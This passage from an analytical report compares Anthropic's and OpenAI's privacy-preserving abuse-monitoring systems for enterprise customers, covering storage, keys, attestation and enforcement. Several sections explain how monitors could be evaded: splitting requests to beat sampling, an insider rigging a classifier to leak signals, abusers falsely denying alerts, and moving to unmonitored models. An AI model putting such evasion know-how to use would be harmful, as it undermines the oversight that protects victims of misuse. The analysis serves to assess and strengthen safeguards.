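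### How EFS handles a contract

Say the law firm from earlier sections uses Fable 5.2 under EFS to summarise a merger agreement. The usual classifiers score the request as it passes, and the model answers. The prompt and output then go to the firm's own cloud storage, on either Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The firm sets the access rules, keeps the audit log and encrypts the text with its own key. It must keep the text for 30 days.

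Monitoring software later reads the stored conversations together and looks for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or a stolen key. If it finds any, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, writes that the case includes information such as a harm category, its status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or outputs. The firm's security staff can fetch the case from storage or through an API, use the IDs to find the flagged contracts, and report back to Anthropic.

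Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also receives an alert, although it can't open the related text. A reader of Anthropic's September announcement could easily conclude otherwise, because it stressed that flags go directly to the customer. From the alert, Anthropic might learn that software suspects fraud somewhere in the firm's traffic, but not which client is involved. If the firm is known to have one client under investigation, that may already be more than it wants to disclose.

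Who runs the monitoring depends on where the firm buys the model. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. A law firm that already keeps its files with Amazon doesn't have to trust a second company with the text. Help Net Security describes no such separation for customers who buy directly from Anthropic, so Anthropic presumably runs the software for them. Microsoft Foundry is not yet supported.

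The firm should also check which parts of EFS it has switched on. In its September announcement, Anthropic listed customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. A firm that chose customer-owned storage without fully automated review would have its logs in its own account, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to review them.

Keeping each customer's text apart probably makes some attackers harder to catch. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built, described earlier, found people who used many accounts because it could compare similar requests from all those accounts in one place. Under EFS, the text is kept in separate stores under separate keys. The software could still compare data derived from the text, such as vectors, if it took that data out of each store, but Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether the software does this.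 Anthropic describes monitoring "across time and accounts", which could refer only to a single customer's accounts.

### What is a 15-minute scan?

Turow told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. This could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes, that a scan starts every 15 minutes, or that each one covers 15 minutes of traffic. Anthropic's announcement doesn't clarify which, because it mentions only a "rolling window" of traffic, with no length or schedule.

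Turow most likely meant that a scan takes about 15 minutes. A scan that covered only 15 minutes of traffic would miss the attacks that Anthropic gives as its reason for keeping 30 days of it, and few people would call a scan every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, occasional. If 15 minutes is how long a scan takes, customers still don't know how often the scans happen.

The cost of reading the data also suggests where the software runs or how often it rereads the data. Anthropic says that the cloud company bills the customer for reads and for moving data out, and Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial" beside what customers already pay for cloud storage. If a customer stores one terabyte of conversations and moving data out of the cloud costs 9 cents a gigabyte, rereading everything every 15 minutes would move 96 terabytes a day and cost about $8,600 a day. For the fees to be immaterial, the software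 must either run in the same cloud as the data, where moving it costs little or nothing, or reread the data less often.

How often the scan runs matters for quick attacks, such as the three-hour takeover of a cloud system described earlier. A scan every 15 minutes could catch such an attack in progress, whereas a nightly scan would report it the next morning.

A customer in the beta could probably find out when scans start and how long they last without asking Anthropic. Cloud storage can log every time a program opens a file, so a customer who has turned on that logging can check the times of the reads.

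### The two forms of PSP

OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September, according to the Russian article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). PSP comes in two forms, and customers may not be able to choose between them.

The first is ZDR with PSP. The customer sets up storage that it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find a risk, OpenAI gets an alert with a category and a severity but none of the text. The customer gets the full alert and can look up the requests in its own records. OpenAI can use its alert to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share text to appeal. In its August preview, OpenAI doesn't say how often the software runs, on whose machines, or how long the customer must keep the text.

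The second form is Private Retention with PSP, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off. OpenAI stores the text in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. Software can examine the text, but people can't unless the law requires it. OpenAI reserves the right to impose this form on particular customers, after written notice, by declaring a model ineligible for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring.

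OpenAI may impose Safety Retention only to investigate or prevent severe risks, but its published terms set no such condition on Private Retention. OpenAI could therefore require storage for its strongest models, one customer at a time, without suspecting any of those customers of misuse. Employees would not ordinarily read the stored text.

Private Retention also seems to store less than a full log. OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. This is better for privacy than keeping everything, but worse for catching an attack whose parts all look innocent. Suppose OpenAI keeps one in ten unflagged requests (an invented rate), and an attacker splits a job into five requests, none of which is flagged. The chance that OpenAI keeps at least two of the five, the minimum needed to connect any of them, is about 8%. At any low rate, sampling will work much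 better against someone who continues for months than against someone who finishes in an afternoon.

It is unclear who can decrypt these logs. In August, OpenAI said that when it stored the text, the customer would control the keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. The current terms for Private Retention mention encryption but not who holds the keys. They also allow human review where the law requires it, which OpenAI could not do alone if only the customer could decrypt the text. That suggests OpenAI may have kept the ability to decrypt it, though the exception could mainly cover suspected child sexual abuse images, which OpenAI keeps for human review under every arrangement. A hospital or law firm that receives notice of Private Retention has reason to ask who holds the keys before it sends anything else.

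OpenAI also sells a separate protection, Enterprise Key Management, which lets customers encrypt content at OpenAI with keys from their own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to OpenAI's documentation, it applies to application state, such as saved files. The documentation doesn't say that it covers abuse monitoring logs, so customers who use it may not control the key to those logs.

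Private Retention also covers less of OpenAI's API than ZDR does. Thirteen endpoints qualify for ZDR, but only three of them qualify for Private Retention: the two main ways of asking a model a question, and a newer one called Decisions. Private Retention does not cover image generation, speech or live conversation.

| | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use it | The customer, if eligible | The customer, if approved for ZDR | OpenAI, after written notice |
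| Where the text is stored | The customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| How much is stored | All prompts and outputs, for 30 days | Not stated | Flagged content and a sample |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview; the current terms don't say |
| Who runs the monitoring | Amazon or Google on their own platforms; otherwise presumably Anthropic | OpenAI, on machines it has not specified | OpenAI |
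| How often it runs | "Occasional" scans | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the provider receives | An alert and metadata | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case with transcript IDs | A full alert | An alert |
| When provider staff may read text | Never, according to Anthropic | Suspected child abuse images, or text the customer shares | The same, and where the law requires it |

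The two companies have similar designs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* examined them together as early as September. Outsiders can learn more about who runs the software in EFS, while OpenAI has been more specific about what its own staff receive.

### How software reads text that staff "cannot see"

OpenAI's software reads the stored text, though the company says its staff cannot access it. Both can be true because ordinary encryption protects a file only in storage or crossing a network, and software must decrypt the file to analyse it.

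Customer-managed keys typically work in two layers. The storage system encrypts each file with a data key, and the customer's master key then encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a key service that the customer controls. To read a file, the monitor requests the decrypted data key from the key service. The service checks the customer's access rules, records the request and, if the rules allow it, returns the key. The monitor then decrypts the file, which stays in the computer's memory as readable text until the monitor has finished.

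Because it holds the master key, the law firm can refuse the next request and see how many came before, but it can't prevent the monitor from copying the text after decrypting it. The provider can forbid its employees to log in to the machine that runs the monitor, but it could later change that rule.

Moving the log into the customer's storage also doesn't protect the text while the model is processing it. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) describes both companies as moving from a promise not to look at customers' data to an architecture in which they can't. This is broadly right about an employee who wants to browse old prompts in a customer's own storage, but it overstates the protection for text that a model or a monitor is processing on an ordinary server.

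### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect data during processing as well. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and typically encrypts the area's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. An administrator can start, stop or unplug the machine, but should see only scrambled data inside the protected area. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* compares this area to a vault inside the processor.

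Large models run mostly on specialised chips such as graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those too. An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference outlines two approaches. One uses AI chips with the protection built in. The other, for chips without it, passes data through a protected area on the ordinary processor, and the designers have to block every other route to the AI chip.

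Providers have their own reason to want this hardware, because it can hide the model's weights from a thief or a cloud company's staff, just as it hides a customer's prompt from the operator. Anthropic's paper treats model confidentiality and data confidentiality as two aspects of one system.

A vault is of little use if the customer can't tell whether it is real. Attestation is meant to answer that, and a simplified version works as follows. The customer sends the machine a random number *n*. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded,

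h = H(software)

where *H* is a hash function, so any change to the software changes *h* completely. The protected area also creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and publishes one of them, *e*. The chip then signs *h*, *n* and *e* together with a secret key that it derives from secrets its manufacturer built in.

The customer's program checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that *h* matches a version of the software it approved, and that *n* is the number it just sent, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. If all three checks pass, the program encrypts the prompt with *e*. Only the protected area holds the matching decryption key, so only the approved software can read the prompt.

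The same method could protect the stored logs. The law firm's key service could refuse to unlock any file unless the monitor proved, by attestation, that it was running an approved version inside protected hardware. The firm would then have evidence that the program reading its contracts was the one the provider had described. Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's preview of PSP says that the monitoring works this way, but OpenAI is at least thinking about it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks, and names software updates and appeals among the problems still to solve.

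### Private Inference

OpenAI first showed Private Inference on 29 September 2026 and announced on 25 November that it had begun testing the feature with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted while the model processes them in isolated hardware, and that others can independently verify the hardware's security. If that works as described, OpenAI's administrators could not read the merger agreement even while the model was summarising it.

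Outsiders still know little about the project. The day after the announcement, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the names of the testers, a launch date or a price. The employee who runs the project said OpenAI was acquiring confidential computing capacity to expand. That suggests a shortage of suitable hardware, so even a successful test might not lead quickly to a general release.

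Apple, Google and Meta already run systems of this kind, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Jones (2025), in *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users*, describes a smaller company, NEAR AI, whose software encrypts each prompt on the user's device and decrypts it only inside protected Intel or Nvidia hardware. The company says one advantage is that a model provider can't hand over chats in a lawsuit if it can't read them. Many of OpenAI's customers would like that assurance after the New York Times case.

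Private Inference creates a problem for abuse monitoring. If only software inside the protected hardware can read the prompts, the classifiers have to run there too or they stop working. OpenAI sells Private Inference and PSP together as Private Intelligence, so it presumably intends to combine them. It would then need protected hardware for the model, the classifiers and whatever software compares requests over weeks. That software would be the hardest to secure because it has to carry information from one request to the next, while many confidential systems get part of their security from keeping nothing after each answer.

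### What the customer still has to trust

With attestation, customers depend less on the provider and more on the hardware maker. The chip's signature is reliable only if Intel, AMD or Nvidia designed the chip properly and kept its signing keys safe. Jones makes this point about NEAR AI, whose users rely on Intel and Nvidia technology to work as advertised. Most businesses already trust these companies with everything they do on a computer, so they may accept this easily. But a flaw in one widely used chip could expose many providers' customers at once.

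A more serious weakness is physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and memory and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD chips. An attacker with such keys could forge an attestation. The attack requires opening the server, which rules out most hackers but not the people who run the data centre, whom confidential computing is supposed to shut out. A customer can still largely rely on the technology for protection from a curious employee at the provider, but not from a company that deliberately deceives it.

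Information can also leak through side channels, without anyone breaking the encryption. An administrator may be able to observe how long a request takes, how much memory it uses and how long the answer is. These observations would rarely reveal the price in a merger agreement, but they might reveal that the firm sent a 200-page document at midnight and then forty short questions, which could help someone who already suspected a takeover.

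Software updates are probably the problem customers will meet most often. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it behaves well. Every time the provider changes a classifier, the fingerprint changes too, and the customer has to decide whether to approve the new version. If the provider publishes the code, the customer or a paid expert can inspect it. Otherwise, the customer can only check that the fingerprint matches the one the provider supplied, which doesn't show what the program does. Providers have a good reason not to publish, because an attacker with a copy of the classifier could keep testing disguised requests against it. They could let outside auditors examine each version in private, but the provider may need to update within hours when someone finds a new jailbreak, and few audits are that fast.

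The signal itself can leak information. Suppose a provider uses 16 harm categories and 4 levels of severity. Each signal is then one of 64 possibilities and carries at most 6 bits of information. A single page of a contract contains about 3,000 characters, so nobody could reconstruct it from honest signals. But a dishonest insider who could alter the classifier could make it send a harmless-looking "fraud, low" whenever a document mentioned the takeover of a particular company, and that one bit would be worth a lot of money to a trader. This is why the essay on private AI clouds counts abuse monitoring systems among the things that users still have to trust. Monitoring requires a way to send signals out of the protected system, so customers who want monitoring have to accept one.

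### What can anyone check today?

A business that signs up for EFS or PSP can verify some of the companies' claims with its own records, but it has to trust others unless the provider lets in an auditor.

| Claim | Can the customer check it? |
|---|---|
| The stored text is in the customer's own account | Yes, under EFS and ZDR with PSP, in its storage settings |
| Only permitted software opens the stored text | Partly; logs show which account opened a file, not what the software did with it |
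| A Safety Case contains no prompts or outputs | Yes, by opening one |
| The provider receives no text with its own alert | No |
| The provider has deleted its temporary copy | No |
| Staff can't read text while software processes it | No, unless the system uses attestation |
| The monitoring catches misuse and rarely flags innocent work | No; neither company's announcement gives error rates |

People who are not customers can read the terms and see whether the wording changes, but they can't inspect a Safety Case or an attestation. The companies' chosen testers are better able to check. According to Abdullahi, Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried EFS before the public beta. Private Inference may let its first users examine the proof that the hardware sends.

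In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the advisory firm Greyhound Research, calls OpenAI's design entirely feasible, since security teams have worked from derived indicators instead of raw content for a generation. He thinks the main difficulty is that customers will struggle to verify it. OpenAI's response so far is Private Inference and a technical white paper, which it promised for September and now refers to in its documentation. The paper can explain what the system is supposed to do, but only something like attestation can show customers that the system running today is the one described.

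Gogia also objects that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. Under both ZDR with PSP and EFS, the customer's own storage can serve as the memory. But if the software keeps scores or vectors between scans to avoid rereading everything, those are also a memory, and neither company said in its announcement where they would be stored or when they would expire. Some of these records, like TwinGate's vectors in an earlier section, could reveal a good deal about the original text. A law firm that has promised to leave no copy with outsiders should ask about them as well as about the prompts.

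Another objection is that the customer now has to investigate possible misuse. Gogia says ZDR only moves this burden, and Help Net Security pointed out in September that the customer's security team now has to handle the queue of alerts. Anthropic can fairly answer that the large banks asked for this arrangement, since their own staff already have clearance to read the material. But a small company without a security team didn't ask for it, and has to do the work anyway to keep its prompts private.

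Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, is more optimistic and expects systems like PSP to make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI. Kaushik adds that whether these systems satisfy laws such as the GDPR will depend on implementation details. Customers have the most trouble getting those details. A hospital's lawyers can approve a storage location and a key policy from the documents they have, but they can't yet assess a monitor when they don't know where it runs, what data it keeps or how often it is wrong.

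## Can a usage policy be enforced when only the customer can read the evidence?

The provider can mostly enforce its usage policy if the customer is honest, because such a customer wants to stop a thief or a rogue employee at least as much as the provider does. If the customer profits from the misuse or commits it, the provider can still cut off access, but it must rely on a short alert that it cannot check against the text. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and Private Safety Processing (PSP), the monitoring systems from the last section, therefore depend heavily on which customers the providers admit.

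### After an alert

Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS that OpenAI wants to receive the alert and leave the case with the customer. Under PSP, the customer investigates, but OpenAI can act against the account based on the alert's category and severity alone. In OpenAI's August preview, the customer can choose whether to share text and has no deadline to reply.

Anthropic gives customers of the Claude Platform, its own API service, seven calendar days to review the transcripts listed in a Safety Case and respond, according to Abdullahi. Metz describes a looser arrangement in which the customer "can decide how to respond". Both accounts could be right if the customer must answer but may choose what to do about the misuse.

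Abdullahi mentions no penalty for a customer that doesn't reply. A likely one is the loss of private terms, which Anthropic can withdraw. Google Cloud is more explicit about its own monitoring. Its employees may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts, and a customer that doesn't address the behaviour may lose access. A bank that signs up for EFS should ask Anthropic to explain the penalty as clearly, including whether missing a deadline over a holiday could stop its service.

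The customer may not be able to read the monitored copy, which Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data", either. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer stores this data under its own key, but the format prevents its team from reading it directly. The sealed records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and outputs, and Anthropic may want to hide that reasoning from competitors who could train their own models on it. Unless Anthropic supplies a tool for opening flagged transcripts, the customer's security team needs its own readable log to look up the IDs in a Safety Case. A company that kept no such log, perhaps to protect its privacy, would have to explain the flagged conversation within a week without being able to read it.

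Anthropic might hold some of the text too. Its documentation treats EFS as a form of zero data retention (ZDR), and its exception for retaining flagged content for two years applies even under ZDR. But Help Net Security reports that no Anthropic employee can review conversation content under EFS. If both sources are accurate, Anthropic could be storing text that only its software may read.

### A stolen key at an honest bank

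Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses it to attack other companies. The bank has strong reasons to act, since it pays for the thief's requests and victims may trace the attack to its account. It can do so without reading the requests, by cancelling the key and issuing a new one.

A thief using the bank's key sends requests straight to the provider, not through the bank's applications, so they don't appear in the bank's own log. If a Safety Case lists transcripts that match no request in that log, someone else is probably using the key.

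If the sealed copy is the only record of the thief's requests, neither the bank nor Anthropic can easily learn which companies the thief attacked. Anthropic's investigators needed ten days to map the 2025 espionage campaign, and under EFS they might have had only a harm category and a list of IDs. EFS could therefore end a theft quickly but still do little for the people the thief has harmed.

Seven days is also a long time in a cyberattack, which can be over in hours. A bank with a round-the-clock security desk can feed Safety Cases into the system that collects its other security alerts, but at a smaller firm, a case that arrives on a weekend may go unread until Monday. Anthropic gets its own alert, so it could suspend the key when the signs of theft are strong. Few honest customers would object.

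### A rogue employee

Now suppose the key is safe, but a bank employee uses the model to disguise payments to a private account. The monitoring software might label this as fraud, but it might also give that label to requests from the bank's fraud investigators, who routinely ask about such tricks. The bank can tell the two apart because it knows who sent each request and which payments that person approved, and it can question the sender.

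Large companies already watch for misconduct by their own staff, and Anthropic says these companies wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents. The customer's reviewer will usually do better than the provider's with misconduct by staff, because most of the evidence is outside the prompts.

The bank may still prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, especially if the fraud would embarrass it or lead to a fine. Dismissal is enough to enforce the provider's usage policy, since the misuse stops, but the people who lost money may never hear about the fraud.

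Customer review fails if the rogue employee is the administrator who receives the alerts, because that person could close a case and tell Anthropic it was a false positive. A large bank can guard against this by sending every case to two departments, but that isn't possible at a company with one IT manager.

### A reseller whose clients are the abusers

Take a software company that sells access to a model to 500 clients, one of which uses it to write phishing emails. The reseller earns money from this client, but if it ignores the alerts, the provider may close the account that serves all 500. Let *r* be the revenue from the abusive client, *R* the revenue from all clients, and *q* the probability that the provider closes the account if the reseller does nothing. Dropping the client pays if

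q × R > r

If all clients pay the same, the abuser's revenue *r* is 0.2% of the reseller's total *R*, so the reseller should drop the client even if it estimates the chance of closure at only 1%. If the abuser brings in 40% of the revenue, the reseller gains by keeping the client unless it estimates the chance at above 40%. A reseller that serves mostly abusers might accept closures and open new accounts.

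Even a willing reseller may have no right to read its clients' text. For example, a reseller that has promised law firms confidentiality would have to forward the alert to the firm concerned and wait for an answer. Both companies would have to do their part within the seven days, and the firm reading the text could itself be the abuser.

It helps if the provider knows which client sent each request. Anthropic keeps its user profiles until the customer deletes them, even under zero data retention (ZDR). If the profiles are accurate, Anthropic could ask the reseller to remove one client and leave the other 499 alone. But the reseller supplies the details in the profiles, and a dishonest reseller could spread an abuser's requests over several invented clients.

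### A customer that is itself the abuser

A criminal group could register a company, obtain private terms and run attacks through its own account. It could then delete the stored records, withdraw the encryption key, or answer every Safety Case by saying the software had made a mistake. If Anthropic asked for the text, the group could write an innocent prompt and submit that instead.

Deleting records would be risky for the customer. The provider handles every request before the text reaches the customer's storage, so it could compare the number of requests it answered with the number of records its monitor finds. It could reasonably suspend a customer over missing records or a withdrawn key, whatever the text contained. The sealed format Exame describes would probably also make it hard to replace a damaging record with a harmless one.

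The group couldn't easily escape by using other parts of the API. Under EFS, Anthropic's batch service doesn't accept new jobs and its hosted agents don't run. EFS doesn't cover uploaded files, so Anthropic's ordinary storage rules apply to them.

Lying about the evidence is safer for the group than deleting it. The provider would have a category, a severity and the company's denial, just as it would after a false positive. It can still close the account, because it doesn't need proof to stop selling to someone. But without the text, it would struggle to warn the targets or recognise the same group's work in other accounts.

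### What customers' reviewers know and what they miss

Anthropic argues that customer review lets a person confirm real misuse and clear false positives, and that the customer's own staff already have clearance to read the text. These staff also know things the provider would have to ask about, such as who approved a penetration test.

A customer's reviewers may not know enough to judge misuse outside their own trade. A bank's security team should recognise fraud, but it may not know whether a question about modifying a virus is dangerous. A provider could hire a biologist to review such flags from all its customers, but most customers have too few flags to justify hiring one.

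The companies that tried these systems early were also much better staffed than most. Microsoft and Databricks were among the first to test PSP, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Their experience is weak evidence of how a ten-person start-up would cope.

No single customer can see all of an attack that is spread over several companies. If a group splits the work among API keys stolen from ten companies, each company's security team may receive a minor alert and reasonably dismiss it. The provider receives all ten alerts, but ten low-severity cyber alerts in a day may not stand out when it has thousands of customers.

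For one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google Cloud allows its software to turn logged prompts and responses into "anonymized shingles", which are something between text and labels, and to analyse usage patterns. Shingles are normally short, overlapping runs of words, which software often converts into codes. Two texts with many codes in common probably share whole passages, so a provider could find the same attack script in ten customers' traffic without anyone reading it. Google doesn't say whether it compares customers in this way. The codes may also reveal more than they appear to, because someone who knows the method can guess a phrase, compute its code and search for it.

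### When the alert is wrong

Suppose that monitoring software raises 100 alerts, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong. All 50 innocent customers deny any misuse. Among the 50 with real misuse, a fraction *d* also deny it. The share of denials that are false is then

d / (1 + d)

If the provider has admitted mostly honest customers, most of the misuse would come from thieves and rogue employees, whom the customers are glad to report, so *d* might be 10%. Only 9% of denials would then be false, and the provider could accept most of them. If most of the misuse comes from the customers themselves, *d* might be 90%. Then 47% of denials would be false, and the provider would learn little from a denial.

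If the provider suspended all 100 accounts on the label alone, it would punish 50 innocent customers without learning which ones they were. It can estimate its error rate only from the customers' reports, which it can't check. The provider may learn little even from an honest report. Anthropic doesn't use EFS content to train its classifiers, so it may learn that a flag on a chemical company was wrong but not what caused the error.

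Appeals matter more when only the customer can read the evidence. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026, the rate was about 11%. These figures cover all kinds of accounts, and Anthropic could presumably reread the text in many of the cases.

OpenAI may reassess a decision on appeal in light of any additional information the customer provides. Under PSP, that information would be the only content its staff could see. A law firm that appealed might have to choose between losing the service and showing OpenAI a client's papers. The firm could remove the names or just describe the work, but OpenAI would then have to take more on trust.

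### Substitutes for reading the text

Providers can check customers before granting them private terms. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying for EFS doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic has explained its checks in more detail for its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the limits on security work for approved organisations. Anthropic says an approval covers one organisation and, by default, only work on that organisation's own systems. An organisation needs a separate approval to serve clients.

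Anthropic requires an approved organisation that wants to offer a managed security service to describe who operates the model and what clients receive. The organisation must also confirm six security commitments, name a security contact and give the name and title of the company officer who signs off. Similar rules would suit resellers with private terms, because they give the provider someone to call and make it harder for a banned company to return under another name. They can't prevent a key from being stolen later, and a patient criminal could get around them by buying a respectable company.

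As of April 2026, organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) could not join the programme, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, so a company had to choose between looser limits on hacking and a promise that Anthropic stored nothing. This is hard on honest security firms, but it keeps the most dangerous capabilities from customers whose use Anthropic can't review afterwards.

A tamper-evident log would address the forged prompt. As the provider writes each record to the customer's storage, it could compute

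hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(recordᵢ))

where *H* is a hash function, as in attestation, and *hᵢ₋₁* is the result for the previous record. The provider would keep only the latest result, a string of perhaps 64 characters. If the customer later changed or removed a record, the chain would no longer produce that string. In an appeal, the customer could show one record in full and only the hashes of the others, and the provider could confirm that the record was genuine.

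Such a log can't force a customer to show anything. Anthropic is testing one that lets customers check its record of staff access, and its access feed includes each entry's position in the log. Neither company's announcement of its monitoring system describes such a log for the customer's records. Gogia also warns that PSP is not a forensic record for the customer, and says OpenAI has never claimed it is.

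An independent auditor could read flagged text at the customer's office and tell the provider only whether the customer's answer was true. If the auditor checked a random 5% of denied alerts, a customer would have a 5% chance of being caught after one false denial and about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) after 20. Random audits would work better against persistent abusers than against someone who needs the model for a single attack.

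Outside checks can uncover broken promises. Abdullahi reports that OpenRouter dropped three AI providers and removed 125 endpoints from its ZDR-eligible list after researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or sent through undisclosed third parties. An auditor who reviewed flagged text would need far more access than those researchers had, and many law firms would object to another outsider reading their clients' papers. Neither the EFS announcement nor the PSP preview provides for such an auditor.

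The provider's strongest threat is to withdraw the private terms or, at OpenAI, to impose Safety Retention. A bank that can't lawfully use the model without those terms has a strong reason to respond to its alerts, but the threat is much weaker against a criminal who can open another account.

Putting an end date on a customer's private terms gives the provider a regular chance to reconsider them. AWS says that customers eligible for EFS on Amazon Bedrock have ZDR for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 only until 31 December 2026, after which it will keep all their traffic to those models for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS set this date as part of the move to EFS, but a provider could also use end dates to make every customer with private terms reapply each year.

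### Leaving for models that nobody monitors

Some users may avoid monitoring by switching to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run it on their own hardware. No provider then sees the traffic, so an attacker who switches escapes the usage policy. An honest law firm that switches gains privacy but loses some model quality and any help in noticing that an intruder is using its system.

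It is hard to estimate how many people have switched to running models privately, because doing so leaves no record with a provider and Anthropic's ban figures don't show where banned users go next. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave an estimate when it announced its system. Surveys could count the businesses that have switched, but few attackers would respond to them.

The effect on safety depends partly on how many of the departing attackers the provider would have stopped anyway. Suppose ordinary screening stops a share *c* of them, and the open model is *e* times as useful for their attacks as the provider's model. They do 1 − *c* of their intended harm before leaving and *e* afterwards. If screening stops 30% and the open model is half as useful, the harm falls from 70% to 50%. If screening already stops 75%, as the monitor without memory did in one of Brown and colleagues' simulations,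 the harm doubles from 25% to 50%. Stricter monitoring can therefore increase harm if it drives away attackers whom the provider was already good at stopping, unless it makes up for this by catching more of those who stay.
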